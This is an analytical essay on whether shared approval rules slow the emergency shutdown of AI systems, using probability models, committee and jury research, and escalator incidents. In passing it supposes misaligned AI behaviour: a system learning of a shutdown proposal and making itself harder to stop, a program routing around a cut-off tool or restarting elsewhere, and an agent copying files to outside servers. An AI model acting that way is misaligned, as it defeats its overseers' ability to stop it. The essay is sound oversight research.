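# Whether distributed veto structures slow the emergency shutdown of AI systems

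## What counts as a veto over shutting down an AI system?

The emergency shutdown of an AI system is a deliberate interruption by people who believe that the system is doing serious harm or soon will. In a distributed veto structure, several people or bodies share the decision to interrupt, such as a company's board and its safety team, or the company and a government agency. Sharing the decision guards against one person's error or malice. It may also slow the shutdown, because each additional party has to hear the case and respond, and the AI system can do a great deal in the meantime. Whether there is a delay, and how long it lasts, depends on details that are often left unspecified when people use the word "veto".

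In September 2026, Hall's *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* described new calls for an emergency stop and a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that was still in committee. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall that the trouble with such a switch is the people who would have to decide when to pull it, perhaps before they had all the information.

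### What a halt stops

Shutting down an AI system can mean several different acts. A user can close a conversation, which ends one session but leaves every other copy of the system running. An operator can take away the system's tools, such as its browser or its access to a bank account, leaving it able to do little but write text. The company that runs the model, the trained network at the core of the system, can stop it from answering anyone. Staff can pause a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Someone with access to the building can cut the power or the network connection. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that this last act is probably trivial at a single site and close to impossible on a global scale.

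The different ways of stopping an AI system are not interchangeable. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, distinguishes the model from the program around it. The model only produces output, while the program holds the passwords and uses that output to send emails and place orders. If the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still go through. If the operator stops the program, the model remains available to everyone else who uses it. A rule about who may halt "the system" therefore needs to specify which part it covers. Three overseers could easily agree to withdraw an agent's payment account but disagree about switching off the servers.

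A halt can also do damage. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI, consider defining shutdown as the point at which a system no longer exerts control over its environment. They point out that this would be extremely unsafe for a fast-moving car or an aircraft. People usually want a handoff, in which the system passes control to a human or to another system that can take over. An overseer who refuses to consent to a halt is therefore not always being reckless, because sometimes no person or system is ready to take control.

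### Two opposite powers with one name

A president who vetoes a bill blocks a change to the law. When an AI system is already running, it is less obvious what counts as the change. A veto could block a shutdown, which keeps the system on, or block its continued operation, which turns it off. People use the word for both, so a sentence such as "every member of the oversight board has a veto" could describe either a system that is very hard to stop or one that is very easy to stop.

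A *veto over halting* is one party's power to prevent an AI system from being halted by withholding consent. A *power to halt alone* is one party's power to stop the system without anyone else's consent.

Critch and Krueger raise this choice for designers of systems that answer to several stakeholders. In section 8.3 of their report, they suggest that shutting down some systems should perhaps require the full consensus of the overseers, while for others each stakeholder should perhaps have the authority to command a shutdown alone. They do not say which systems belong in which group, but other parts of the report give reasons for both approaches.

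Critch and Krueger make the case for letting any one overseer stop the system in section 7.3. Suppose that two groups oversee a powerful AI system, and each would gamble with public safety for its own cause, but neither wants to die for the other's. Putting both in charge gives public safety two defenders instead of one. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest building systems that are easy to shut down safely and authorising each member of a diverse committee to start a shutdown. The argument requires that each member can halt the system alone, because under a consensus rule the group that favours a gamble could block a shutdown by withholding its consent.

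Their discussion of committee privacy gives a further reason. An overseer who suspects that a system is misaligned (that it pursues goals its makers did not intend) might hesitate to propose a shutdown that the others could reject, because the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. A member who can halt the system alone does not face this risk, because the others cannot reject the shutdown.

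But they warn that many people could suffer or die if a powerful system defers to a single human on whether to shut down a city's electrical grid. Stakeholders who doubt the system might also stop it so often that it becomes useless and nobody wants to share it. That would defeat one purpose of shared control, which they say is to relieve the pressure on rivals to race each other with separate systems. Anyone who can switch off something a society depends on can also threaten to do so. They propose giving such access only to secure and trustworthy institutions and making it revocable. They also see the danger as a reason not to build AI systems whose sudden loss would cause widespread harm. That seems right, but it will not help an overseer who has inherited such a system.

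### Counting consents, and the default

The power to halt a system alone and the power to block a halt are two ends of a scale. Under a *k-of-n* approval rule, *k* of the *n* parties with a say must agree before a halt happens. With three overseers, the power to halt alone is 1-of-3, majority rule is 2-of-3, and full consensus is 3-of-3. Under any such rule, *n* − *k* + 1 parties acting together can block a halt, because they leave only *k* − 1 in favour. Blocking takes two people under 2-of-3 but only one under 3-of-3, so strictly only the consensus rule gives each individual a veto over halting.

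All of this assumes that the system's *default*, meaning what it does if the deciders do nothing or cannot agree, is to keep running. A designer can instead make the default to stop. The simplest shared control that Critch and Krueger mention is a computer that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. Nitzberg described to Hall a version in which each data-centre chip stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Both are forms of *renewable authorisation*, a permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it.

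In this example, a committee of three, Ann, Ben and Carla, may disagree about an AI system. Where a renewal rule applies, the system's current permission is about to expire.

| Rule | Ann wants a halt, Ben and Carla object | Ann and Ben want a halt, Carla objects | Ann wants a halt, Ben objects, Carla is unreachable | Nobody is reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt needs 3 of 3 | runs | runs | runs | runs |
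| Halt needs 2 of 3 | runs | stops | runs | runs |
| Halt needs 1 of 3 | stops | stops | stops | runs |
| Running needs 3 of 3 | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| Running needs 2 of 3 | runs | stops | stops | stops |
| Running needs 1 of 3 | runs | runs | runs | stops |

The two majority rules always give the same result when all three members vote. If Carla is on a plane and can't vote, and the other two disagree, the system keeps running under one rule and stops under the other. Under each rule, her absence has the same effect as a vote for the default.

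A rule for running a system can also be restated as a rule for stopping it. If running needs *r* consents out of *n*, then *n* − *r* + 1 refusals stop the system. Unanimity is therefore the most cautious rule when it is required for running (*r* = *n*), because any member can halt the system alone, and the least cautious when it is required for halting, because any member can keep the system going. This equivalence breaks down when members are absent, as the last column shows, and it doesn't account for timing. A chip that needs a signal every minute stops within about a minute of losing it, but a licence renewed monthly could leave a dangerous system running for weeks unless someone can also stop it between renewals.

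One organisation can use both defaults. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff may immediately halt a training run that is under way. At set checkpoints, such as the end of the first phase of training or the first internal use of the model, the project's board must approve further work by a supermajority vote. If the board is divided, a training run already under way therefore continues unless someone halts it, while work waiting at a checkpoint stays paused.

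A party can have a veto over halting without a written rule that grants it. Perez observes that different parties may hold the permissions on which a lasting halt depends, so no single party can stop the system even though the capacity to stop it exists. If the developer controls the model, a customer controls the tools, a cloud company controls the servers, and a complete stop needs all three, then the arrangement is 3-of-3 in practice and each party has a veto, regardless of the contract terms.

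### Two kinds of error, and the way back

A *missed stop* is a failure to halt in time when the danger is real. A *false stop* is a halt ordered when no danger justifies it. Perez's simplest case is the emergency button on an escalator, which anyone present may press and which can involve either error. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat as the steps caught it. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Transit officials in Washington once left their buttons unadvertised because they feared false stops by pranksters, which could make riders fall. They ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and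 strangled the rider.

A higher *k* makes it harder for one mistaken or malicious person to cause a false stop of an AI system, but easier for that person to cause a missed stop. The harm from a false stop depends on what the system was doing. Pausing a training run for an hour wastes computing time, while cutting off a system that balances a power grid could hurt people.

What counts as a veto also depends on how soon the system can run again. The *restart rule* sets who must agree before a halted system resumes, and it can cancel the effect of the approval rule. Suppose Ann can halt the system alone, but any one of the three members can restart it. Ben can then restart it a minute later, so Ann can only interrupt it briefly. If all three must agree to a restart, Ann can keep the system off for as long as she likes, which gives her nearly as much control as an owner.

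Hastings-Woodhouse tries to avoid both outcomes by making a halt easy to start and harder to extend. A staff member who stops a run might have to send the compliance and risk teams a written justification within the hour. If those teams find the threat credible, they would escalate it to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether training resumes. She also wants the technical teams to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is tolerable, before training resumes. These two requirements conflict if the board deadlocks, because training would resume if the pause needs fresh approval to continue, but would stay halted if the restart needs approval. The rule for restarting therefore needs to specify what happens when the board can't decide.

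### Where the time goes

The length of an emergency shutdown is the sum of several delays, and only one of them involves a vote. Someone or something must notice a sign of danger (detect). Someone must check that the sign is real and work out which system is behind it (verify). Whoever has authority must settle whether to stop it (decide). Then someone has to throw the switch (carry out) and make sure that the activity has actually ceased (confirm):

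*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(verify) + *t*(decide) + *t*(carry out) + *t*(confirm)

The sum is an upper limit if the stages overlap, as they do when engineers prepare the shutdown while the committee is still talking.

Most of what can go wrong lies outside the third term. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the claim that people can simply switch a machine off assumes that they identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. A single decision-maker can fail at each of these steps. Confirming that the system has stopped is easy to forget and may be slow, because, as Perez notes, a program cut off from one tool may try another route, and someone can restart it on a different server.

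An approval rule directly affects only the decision stage. It may also affect other stages indirectly, for instance if people spend longer gathering evidence because they must persuade two colleagues. But abolishing a co-signature directly shortens a shutdown by at most the time the co-signature took. In a hypothetical shutdown, detection takes six hours, verification two hours, the decision ten minutes, the switch five minutes and confirmation an hour. Removing the whole decision stage would shorten the total of nine hours and fifteen minutes by about 2 per cent. If an automatic monitor and an automatic switch cut the other four stages to one minute in total, the same decision would take up ten of the eleven minutes, and a system that does its damage in five minutes would finish before it was shut down.

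Which of these is closer to the truth for AI depends partly on engineering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward technically, as long as the AI systems are confined to data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse says much the same about pausing a single training run, but adds that in practice the need to obtain permissions would prolong the process. If so, the decision stage deserves more attention than the technical one. However, her judgement is about a project that does not exist, and it is not based on measurements of actual halts.

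A decision can be slow without a veto, because a single official can hesitate. Vermeer told Hall that a company has poor incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because stopping carries competitive and operational costs. A chief executive who answers to nobody faces those costs too. The problem may also be a lack of deciders rather than too many. Perez found harmful AI systems that people had the practical means to stop but that no one had clear legal authority to stop.

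After the death on the escalator at Davis station, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and Perez reports that someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes, compared with over twenty the first time. Anyone could press the button on both days, so the delay shrank without any change in who had to agree. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, since different people were there. To blame a veto for a slow halt, an investigator would need to know when the first authorised person asked for the halt, when the last required consent arrived, and what the others were doing in between.

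## How does the number of required approvals change the speed and reliability of a halt?

Suppose an engineer sees an AI agent copying files to outside servers and asks five authorised people to approve a halt. The number of approvals required affects how long she waits for enough answers and how likely those answers are to be right. Given some assumptions about the five people, we can use simple probability to calculate both for every rule from 1-of-5 to 5-of-5. The response times, error rates and costs in this example are illustrative, not measurements of real overseers.

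### Waiting for enough answers

The engineer messages all five people at once. Each takes 20 minutes to answer on average, independently of the others, and for now everyone who answers agrees to the halt. Their response times follow an exponential distribution, so many answers come quickly, a few come very late, and someone who has been silent for half an hour is no more likely to answer in the next minute than someone who has just received the message.

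That last property makes the average wait easy to work out. While all five are silent, answers arrive at five times the rate of a single person, so the first takes 20/5 = 4 minutes on average. Four people are then still silent, and the time they have already taken makes no difference, so the next answer takes a further 20/4 = 5 minutes. The third takes another 6.7 minutes, the fourth another 10, and the last another 20. In general, when *n* people each take *m* minutes on average, the average wait for the *k*-th approval is

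*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)).

In the course notes *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables*, Koski proves the result behind the formula, including that the gaps between successive answers are independent.

The average wait is therefore 4 minutes when one of the five people must approve, 15.7 minutes when three must, and 45.7 minutes when all five must. Nearly half of the 45.7 minutes is spent waiting for the last person to answer. If the engineer instead contacts each person only after the previous one has answered, getting all five approvals takes 100 minutes on average.

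Requiring approval from any three of five people is faster than requiring it from one particular person, who would take 20 minutes. The engineer can act on the first three approvals without waiting for the two slowest people, whereas a single named decider may be slow that day.

This advantage depends on how response times are distributed. If everyone took exactly 20 minutes, every rule would take 20 minutes. If response times were spread evenly between zero and 40 minutes, the third answer would arrive after 20 minutes on average, the same as a single decider's answer. With an exponential distribution, 3-of-5 is faster on average because a few very long delays raise the single decider's average. The rules differ most in how often such long delays occur. The chance of waiting more than an hour is 5% with the single decider, about 0.1% under 3-of-5 and 22.5% under 5-of-5.

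The advantage also depends on having more approvers than the halt requires. Three approvals take 36.7 minutes from a pool of three people, 15.7 from a pool of five and 6.7 from a pool of ten, so knowing the number of required approvals isn't enough to tell whether a halt will be slow.

The calculation so far assumes that the five people don't talk to each other, which is unlikely in an emergency. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), an economic model of how groups approve projects, notes that the time for talking grows with the group. If each of five members needs two minutes to explain what they know, a conference call takes 10 minutes, and separate conversations between each pair, one at a time, take 40. Either would more than cancel the 4.3 minutes that 3-of-5 saved over the single decider.

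The members may also disagree about what to halt. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a large committee that considers randomly arriving proposals one at a time and adopts the first one that enough members approve. In this model, requiring unanimity causes excessive delay, while requiring too small a majority lets poor proposals through. Suppose the five people consider a new plan every ten minutes (cut off the tools, stop the model, unplug the servers), and each independently likes any given plan half the time. On average, a majority would approve a plan after 20 minutes, and all five would agree on one after 320 minutes.

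### Missed stops and false stops

Speed is of little use if the people who answer are wrong. Suppose that each person recognises a real emergency 90% of the time and wrongly sees one 5% of the time when there is none, again independently of the others. Under 1-of-5, the group misses a real emergency only if all five people miss it, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Under 5-of-5, it misses the emergency if even one person does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The same arithmetic gives the other figures. (Engineers use it too, to decide how many sensors must agree before an industrial plant shuts itself down.)

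| Rule | Average wait if everyone agrees | Missed stops, when the danger is real | False stops, when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 min | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 9 min | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 15.7 min | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 25.7 min | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 45.7 min | 41% | 0.00003% |
| One named person | 20 min | 10% | 5% |

Five competent people who must all agree miss real emergencies four times as often as any one of them would alone, but they almost never halt the system by mistake. The 3-of-5 rule is faster than a single decider and leads to fewer missed emergencies and fewer false halts, which is a strong argument for sharing the decision as long as no individual can block it. Choosing among the five-person rules is harder, because each extra required approval reduces false halts but increases missed emergencies.

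### How costs pick the rule

The best number of required approvals depends on how often an alarm is real and how much worse a missed stop is than a false one. Suppose one in ten of the alarms that reach the five people is real, and a missed stop does 100 times as much harm as a false stop. If one false stop counts as one unit of harm, the average harm per alarm is 0.20 under 1-of-5, 0.025 under 2-of-5 and 0.087 under 3-of-5, so 2-of-5 is best. If a missed stop does 10,000 times as much harm as a false stop, 1-of-5 is best, at 0.21 per alarm against 0.48 for 2-of-5 and 8.6 for 3-of-5.

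Treating each vote as evidence makes the reason easier to see. Before anyone votes, the odds that the alarm is real are 1 to 9. A yes is 18 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm (90% against 5%), so each yes multiplies the odds by 18. Each no multiplies them by about 0.105 (10% against 95%). After two yeses and three noes, the odds are roughly 1 to 24, so the alarm is probably false, but halting is still the better choice if a missed stop does more than 24 times as much harm as a false one. After one yes and four noes, the odds are about 1 to 4,070, and a halt makes sense only if a missed stop is more than 4,070 times as harmful.

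By the same calculation, 5-of-5 is the best rule at these error rates only if suddenly halting a sound system does over 1,200 times as much harm as leaving a faulty one in control.

Sah and Stiglitz's committee model contains the general version of this calculation. Their committees vote on investment projects, but a project can equally be a proposed halt. Rejecting a good project then corresponds to a missed stop, and accepting a bad one to a false stop. Write *q* for the multiplier of a yes, *r* for the multiplier of a no, and *β* for the odds that an alarm is false multiplied by the cost of a false stop relative to a missed one. The best *k*, when it lies strictly between zero and *n*, satisfies

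*r*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*q*ᵏ ≥ *β* ≥ *r*ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹*q*ᵏ⁻¹.

In the example, if a missed stop is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary one, *β* is 9/100 = 0.09 and *k* = 2. If it is 10,000 times as harmful, *β* is 0.0009 and *k* = 1.

Sah and Stiglitz also prove that the best *k* rises as the mix of projects gets worse. For halts, this means that more approvals should be required when alarms are less reliable. If only one alarm in a thousand were real, and a missed stop were still 100 times as harmful as a false one, the best rule would move from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5. An organisation that improves its monitoring can therefore require fewer signatures. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, likewise find that the best majority size depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

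A larger group should also require more approvals, though *k* should rise by less than *n*. With ten people and the original costs, the best rule is 4-of-10. On these assumptions, it cuts missed stops from 0.05% to about 0.001% and false stops from 2.3% to 0.1% compared with 2-of-5, and adds only about half a minute to the average wait. However, it requires finding ten competent people, interrupting all of them for every alarm, and keeping their judgements independent.

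### Asking in turn

In many organisations, a request to halt a system goes from an engineer to a manager, then to a director, then to the chief executive. Sah and Stiglitz call this structure a *hierarchy* in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (discussion paper 1985, published 1986). Each level considers only the projects that the level below has approved, and a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one unit can approve a project by itself, and a project that one unit rejects can still go to another. When the proposal is to halt a system, a hierarchy leads to more missed stops, because a refusal at any level is final, while a polyarchy leads to more false stops, because another unit can approve a halt that the first rejected.

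With two people, a polyarchy and a hierarchy produce different outcomes only when the two disagree, in which case the polyarchy halts the system and the hierarchy does not. With the error rates above, and if one alarm in ten is real, the danger is real in about 17% of these disagreements. A second signature is therefore worth requiring only if a missed stop does less than about five times as much harm as a false one.

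Hierarchies remain attractive because they save people's time. In the five-person example, the first person dismisses 95% of false alarms, so a false alarm takes up the time of only 1.05 people on average, while a committee that votes simultaneously uses all five every time. If nine alarms in ten are false, an escalation ladder will look efficient day to day. But a real emergency goes through 4.1 people on average, which takes 82 minutes, and 41% of the time the hierarchy rejects the halt. Even in a polyarchy, the engineer would wait about 22 minutes for a yes in a real emergency if she asked people one by one, compared with roughly 4 if she asked everyone at once.

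All these figures treat a person's error rates as fixed, whatever the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show in their 1985 paper why they might change. The lower level of a hierarchy knows that someone will check its decision, and the upper level knows that someone already has. A unit in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its approval and that some of the projects it sees are another unit's rejects. It therefore demands stronger evidence. Someone who could halt an AI system alone would, by this reasoning, be slower to see an emergency than someone whose approval merely passed the request upwards. Under 1-of-5, false stops would then be rarer than 22.6% and missed stops more common than 0.001%. (People may also hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with weighing evidence.)

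This adjustment can change which structure is better. With fixed error rates, a smaller share of good projects weakens the case for the polyarchy. But in an example where units set their own standards and good and bad projects have equal stakes, Sah and Stiglitz find that the polyarchy does better precisely when fewer than half of the projects are good. Most alarms are probably false, so this result suggests that letting any one party halt a system alone may be less wasteful than the table indicates. However, the result comes from a stylised model of firms, and the stakes in an AI emergency are rarely equal.

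### Majorities and experts

The best-known argument for group decisions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group whose members are each right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. As the group grows through odd sizes, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches certainty. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time.

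The theorem supports consulting several people, but it is a poor argument for requiring a majority before a halt. It treats a missed stop and a false stop as equally bad, and it leaves out the time that voting takes. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a very large group of independent members makes almost perfect decisions under any quota between the two individual approval rates, which are 5% and 90% in this example. The quota matters most in small groups, and an emergency panel is likely to be small.

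Committee members are also unlikely to be equally good at spotting danger. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a committee choosing between two options. The rule weights each member's vote by their skill, and the committee acts when the total weight in favour passes a threshold. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the weight as the logarithm of the ratio between the multiplier of a member's yes and the multiplier of their no. The threshold depends on how likely the danger was before the vote and how harmful each of the two errors would be.

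Suppose that one of the five is a security specialist who recognises 99% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. Her vote should count about 1.8 times as much as anyone else's. If she alone votes to halt, the odds that the danger is real are about 1 to 740, compared with 1 to 4,070 when an ordinary member of the original panel alone does. If a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one, it makes sense to halt on her vote alone but not on an ordinary member's, a distinction that a rule that only counts approvals can't make.

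However, giving every vote equal weight may not reduce accuracy much. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich consider a committee with three members who are right 80% of the time and two who are right 65% of the time. The best weighted rule identifies the true state 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for simple majority. Their example treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so the loss could be greater for emergency halts. Still, a rule that tired people can remember at night may be worth losing a percentage point of accuracy.

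### When everyone looks at the same screen

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes can be dependent even when voters don't influence one another. A secret ballot prevents influence, but people who see the same evidence, use the same methods or work in the same noisy room still tend to be right or wrong together. Five people who oversee an AI system may well all rely on the same monitoring dashboard.

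In the extreme case, the five approvers have nothing to add to each other's information and always reach the same verdict. Every rule then misses 10% of real emergencies and halts the system in 5% of false alarms, as one person would. Unanimity therefore misses far fewer emergencies than in the table, and 1-of-5 misses far more. The rules still differ in speed because people check their messages at different times, so each extra approval delays the halt without making the decision more accurate.

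Partial dependence is more plausible. Suppose the dashboard fails to show 5% of real emergencies, so everyone misses them, and each person still recognises 90% overall. The 1-of-5 rule now misses 5.0% of emergencies instead of 0.001%, and 3-of-5 misses 5.1% instead of 0.86%. Unanimity misses 27.5% instead of 41%, which is still by far the worst result. Beyond a certain point, adding a second source of evidence prevents more missed emergencies than adding another vote.

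The jury theorem has a further difficulty, which the encyclopedia describes as a tension between independence and competence. Votes may be independent given the shared evidence, but when that evidence is misleading, each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that a convincing but false log gives each of the five only a 30% chance of spotting a real emergency. A majority then approves the halt 16% of the time, and all five do so 0.2% of the time, but at least one person spots the emergency 83% of the time. This is perhaps the best statistical argument for letting one person stop a system, because a dissenter can then act when the evidence has fooled most of the group.

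### When someone can't be reached

The waiting-time formula applies only if everyone eventually answers. If one of the five can't be reached and the rest behave as before, the average wait under 1-of-5 rises from 4 minutes to 5. Under 3-of-5 it rises from 15.7 minutes to 21.7, slightly longer than the wait for a named decider who can be reached, and under 5-of-5 the approval never comes.

A fairer comparison allows for the named decider being unreachable. If each person is independently unreachable 10% of the time, a single decider is unavailable for one alarm in ten. A 3-of-5 panel has too few members available 0.86% of the time, and a 5-of-5 panel 41% of the time. These percentages match the missed stops in the table because an absence counts as a vote against the halt. A real 5-of-5 panel would have both absences and misjudgements, so it would do worse than either figure suggests. Absences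 can also share a cause. A failed paging system may cut off all five people, and five people in one time zone are likely to be asleep at the same time.

### When harm grows during the wait

If damage accumulates at a steady rate, the average wait is enough to compare the rules. But many kinds of damage speed up, as when a program spreads from machine to machine, and then long waits do disproportionate harm. Suppose the harm doubles every 20 minutes. Because the gaps between answers are independent, the average growth over the whole wait is the product of the average growth over each gap. By the time of the halt, the harm has grown on average to 1.2 times its initial level under 1-of-5, 1.8 times under 3-of-5 and 9.1 times under 5-of-5. Growth over the average 5-of-5 wait of 45.7 minutes would be only 4.9 times, but the last person sometimes takes hours, which raises the average to 9.1.

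For other harms, a halt helps only if it comes before a deadline. Suppose the agent finishes copying the files after ten minutes. The chance of missing that deadline, counting both slow and mistaken answers, is 11% under 1-of-5, 42% under 2-of-5, 76% under 3-of-5 and over 99% under 5-of-5. The single decider misses it 65% of the time.

Without a deadline, 2-of-5 was the best rule when a missed stop was counted as 100 times as bad as a false one. With ten minutes to act, 1-of-5 is better, with an average loss per alarm of 1.3 compared with 4.2 for 2-of-5. The 2-of-5 rule is better again only if the deadline is longer than about 34 minutes, which is about 1.7 times the average response time. If the five people on call each respond in two minutes on average, 2-of-5 is better once the deadline is longer than about three and a half minutes.

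## Do people hesitate to use a power to stop that they share?

Overseers who share the power to stop an AI system watch each other. They may go along with a majority, leave an unpleasant job to a colleague, or act alone because they think everyone else has missed something. A calculation that treats them as independent voters omits this influence and assumes that each one studies the evidence, forms a view and reports it. Overseers can therefore act more slowly or more hastily than the calculation suggests, depending partly on whether they must agree or can each act alone.

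### Groups that have to agree

After serving as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, the economist Alan Blinder had the impression that committees are slow to change course. He and a colleague, John Morgan, tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, a 2000 working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They compared the same students working alone and in groups of five.

In the first experiment, a computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. The students drew balls one at a time for as long as they liked, then guessed which colour had become more common. A correct guess earned 60 points, and they lost one point for each draw after the change. In 20 sessions, 100 students played alone and then in groups of five around a shared computer. In some group rounds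 the experimenter acted only when three members said to, and in others only when all five did. An overseer of an AI system has a similar problem, because evidence arrives gradually and waiting for more of it has a downside.

In the second experiment, students who had taken an economics course set interest rates in a simulated economy and had to respond when a hidden shock pushed unemployment up or down.

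| Who decides | Urn: draws between the change and the guess | Urn: correct guesses | Economy: periods before reacting | Economy: average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 6.40 | 84.3% | 2.45 | 85.3 |
| Three of five | 6.85 | 89.2% | 2.2 | 88.0 |
| All five | 6.34 | 89.5% | 2.4 | 88.6 |

Groups made better decisions than individuals and needed about as much evidence to reach them. Requiring unanimity did not slow groups down, and in the urn experiment it made them slightly faster. Blinder and Morgan had expected the opposite. When they watched the students, they found it hard to tell which rule a group was using, because as soon as three or four members agreed, the others almost always did too.

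These students did not behave like independent voters. If five people are each right 84.3% of the time, independently of the others, a majority is right 97% of the time, but all five are right only 43% of the time. The real groups were right about 89% of the time under both rules. Everyone in a group saw the same balls, so additional members could help interpret the evidence but could not add any. Adding members also seems to help little, since groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four in a follow-up experiment, Blinder and Morgan's *Leadership in Groups*. In the same experiment, groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

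A unanimity rule could still delay a shutdown in an emergency. Blinder and Morgan counted draws and periods rather than minutes, and they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. The students also shared a goal and a score, so nobody lost anything by giving way. An overseer whose employer loses money whenever the system is off has a reason to hold out against a shutdown.

*Inside the Jury* (Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 1983) reports that mock juries deliberating on a filmed murder trial took longer when they needed a unanimous verdict than when they could decide by majority. This is compatible with the findings on students guessing colours, because jurors have more to argue about. People who want the same thing and see the same evidence may agree quickly under any rule, but a unanimity rule lets anyone who disagrees prolong the argument. A committee of a company's safety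 staff, its sales managers and a regulator probably resembles a jury more than it resembles the students.

### Voting with the others in mind

A unanimity rule can also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) makes this argument about juries, and it also applies to halts. Suppose all five overseers must approve a halt and they vote without talking to each other. As in the earlier example, each recognises 90% of real emergencies and mistakes 5% of false alarms for real ones, and one alarm in ten is real.

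An overseer who sees no danger might reason that her vote matters only if the other four have all voted to halt. If they voted honestly, the odds that the danger is real are then about 11,700 to 1. Her own failure to see it lowers the odds to about 1,200 to 1, so she should vote to halt anyway. But if all five reason this way, their votes are weaker evidence of danger.

Voting reaches equilibrium when members who see no danger vote to halt just often enough that none of them would gain by changing their behaviour. If a missed stop does ten times as much harm as a false one, they vote to halt 53% of the time. The group then misses 21% of real emergencies and halts the system in 5.4% of cases where there is no emergency. A single overseer with the same judgement would miss only 10% of emergencies and halt the system unnecessarily in 5% of the other cases. If a missed stop does 100 times as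 much harm, everyone always votes to halt, so the vote gives no information about whether there is an emergency.

This argument holds only if people calculate carefully and can't talk to each other, whereas the students in Blinder and Morgan's experiment could tell each other what they thought. This is a good reason to let overseers talk before a unanimous vote, if the emergency allows it.

### Leaving it to someone else

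When any one person can stop the system, nobody has to persuade the others, but each person can hope that someone else will act. Darley and Latané (1968) studied this problem with students who heard, over an intercom, what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Students were less likely to seek help when they believed more people were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

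*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the idea as a game. Each of *n* people gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. For someone who can halt an AI system, *c* might represent a manager's anger or damage to their career. A person alone would always act, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero, but in a group each person would rather someone else did.

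Suppose that each person fails to act with probability *q*. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting yields *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 people also fail to act, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. If people behave alike and sometimes act and sometimes wait, the two options must be equally good, which means that *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

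If the cost of acting (*c*) is a tenth of the benefit (*b*), the chance that nobody acts is 1% for two people, 5.6% for five and 7.7% for ten, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. In a group of five, each person acts only 44% of the time. Diekmann points out that people gain very little from this arrangement, since their average payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as each would get by always acting.

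The result weakens the case for letting any one of five people halt a system. If each person independently overlooks one real emergency in ten but always acts on those they see, the group misses only 0.001% of emergencies, while a lone overseer with the same error rate misses 10%. In the volunteer's dilemma, the group misses 5.6% even if everyone recognises the danger. Sharing the power still helps, but most of its advantage is lost.

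Better training might not bring that advantage back. If each of the five overlooks some emergencies but is certain of those she notices, the chance that nobody acts is still 5.6% in the model, because people who are better at spotting danger also rely more on each other to act. Reducing the personal harm from ordering a halt helps more. If that harm falls from a tenth of the benefit to a hundredth, the chance that nobody acts falls to 0.3%. A company that wants its staff to use a stop button should therefore consider how it treats those who have pressed it.

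Laboratory subjects tend to be more willing to act than the model predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but contrary to the model, the share of groups with no volunteer did not rise. The figure of 5.6% is therefore probably too pessimistic for people who know they are facing an emergency and how to stop it.

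### The escalator at Davis station

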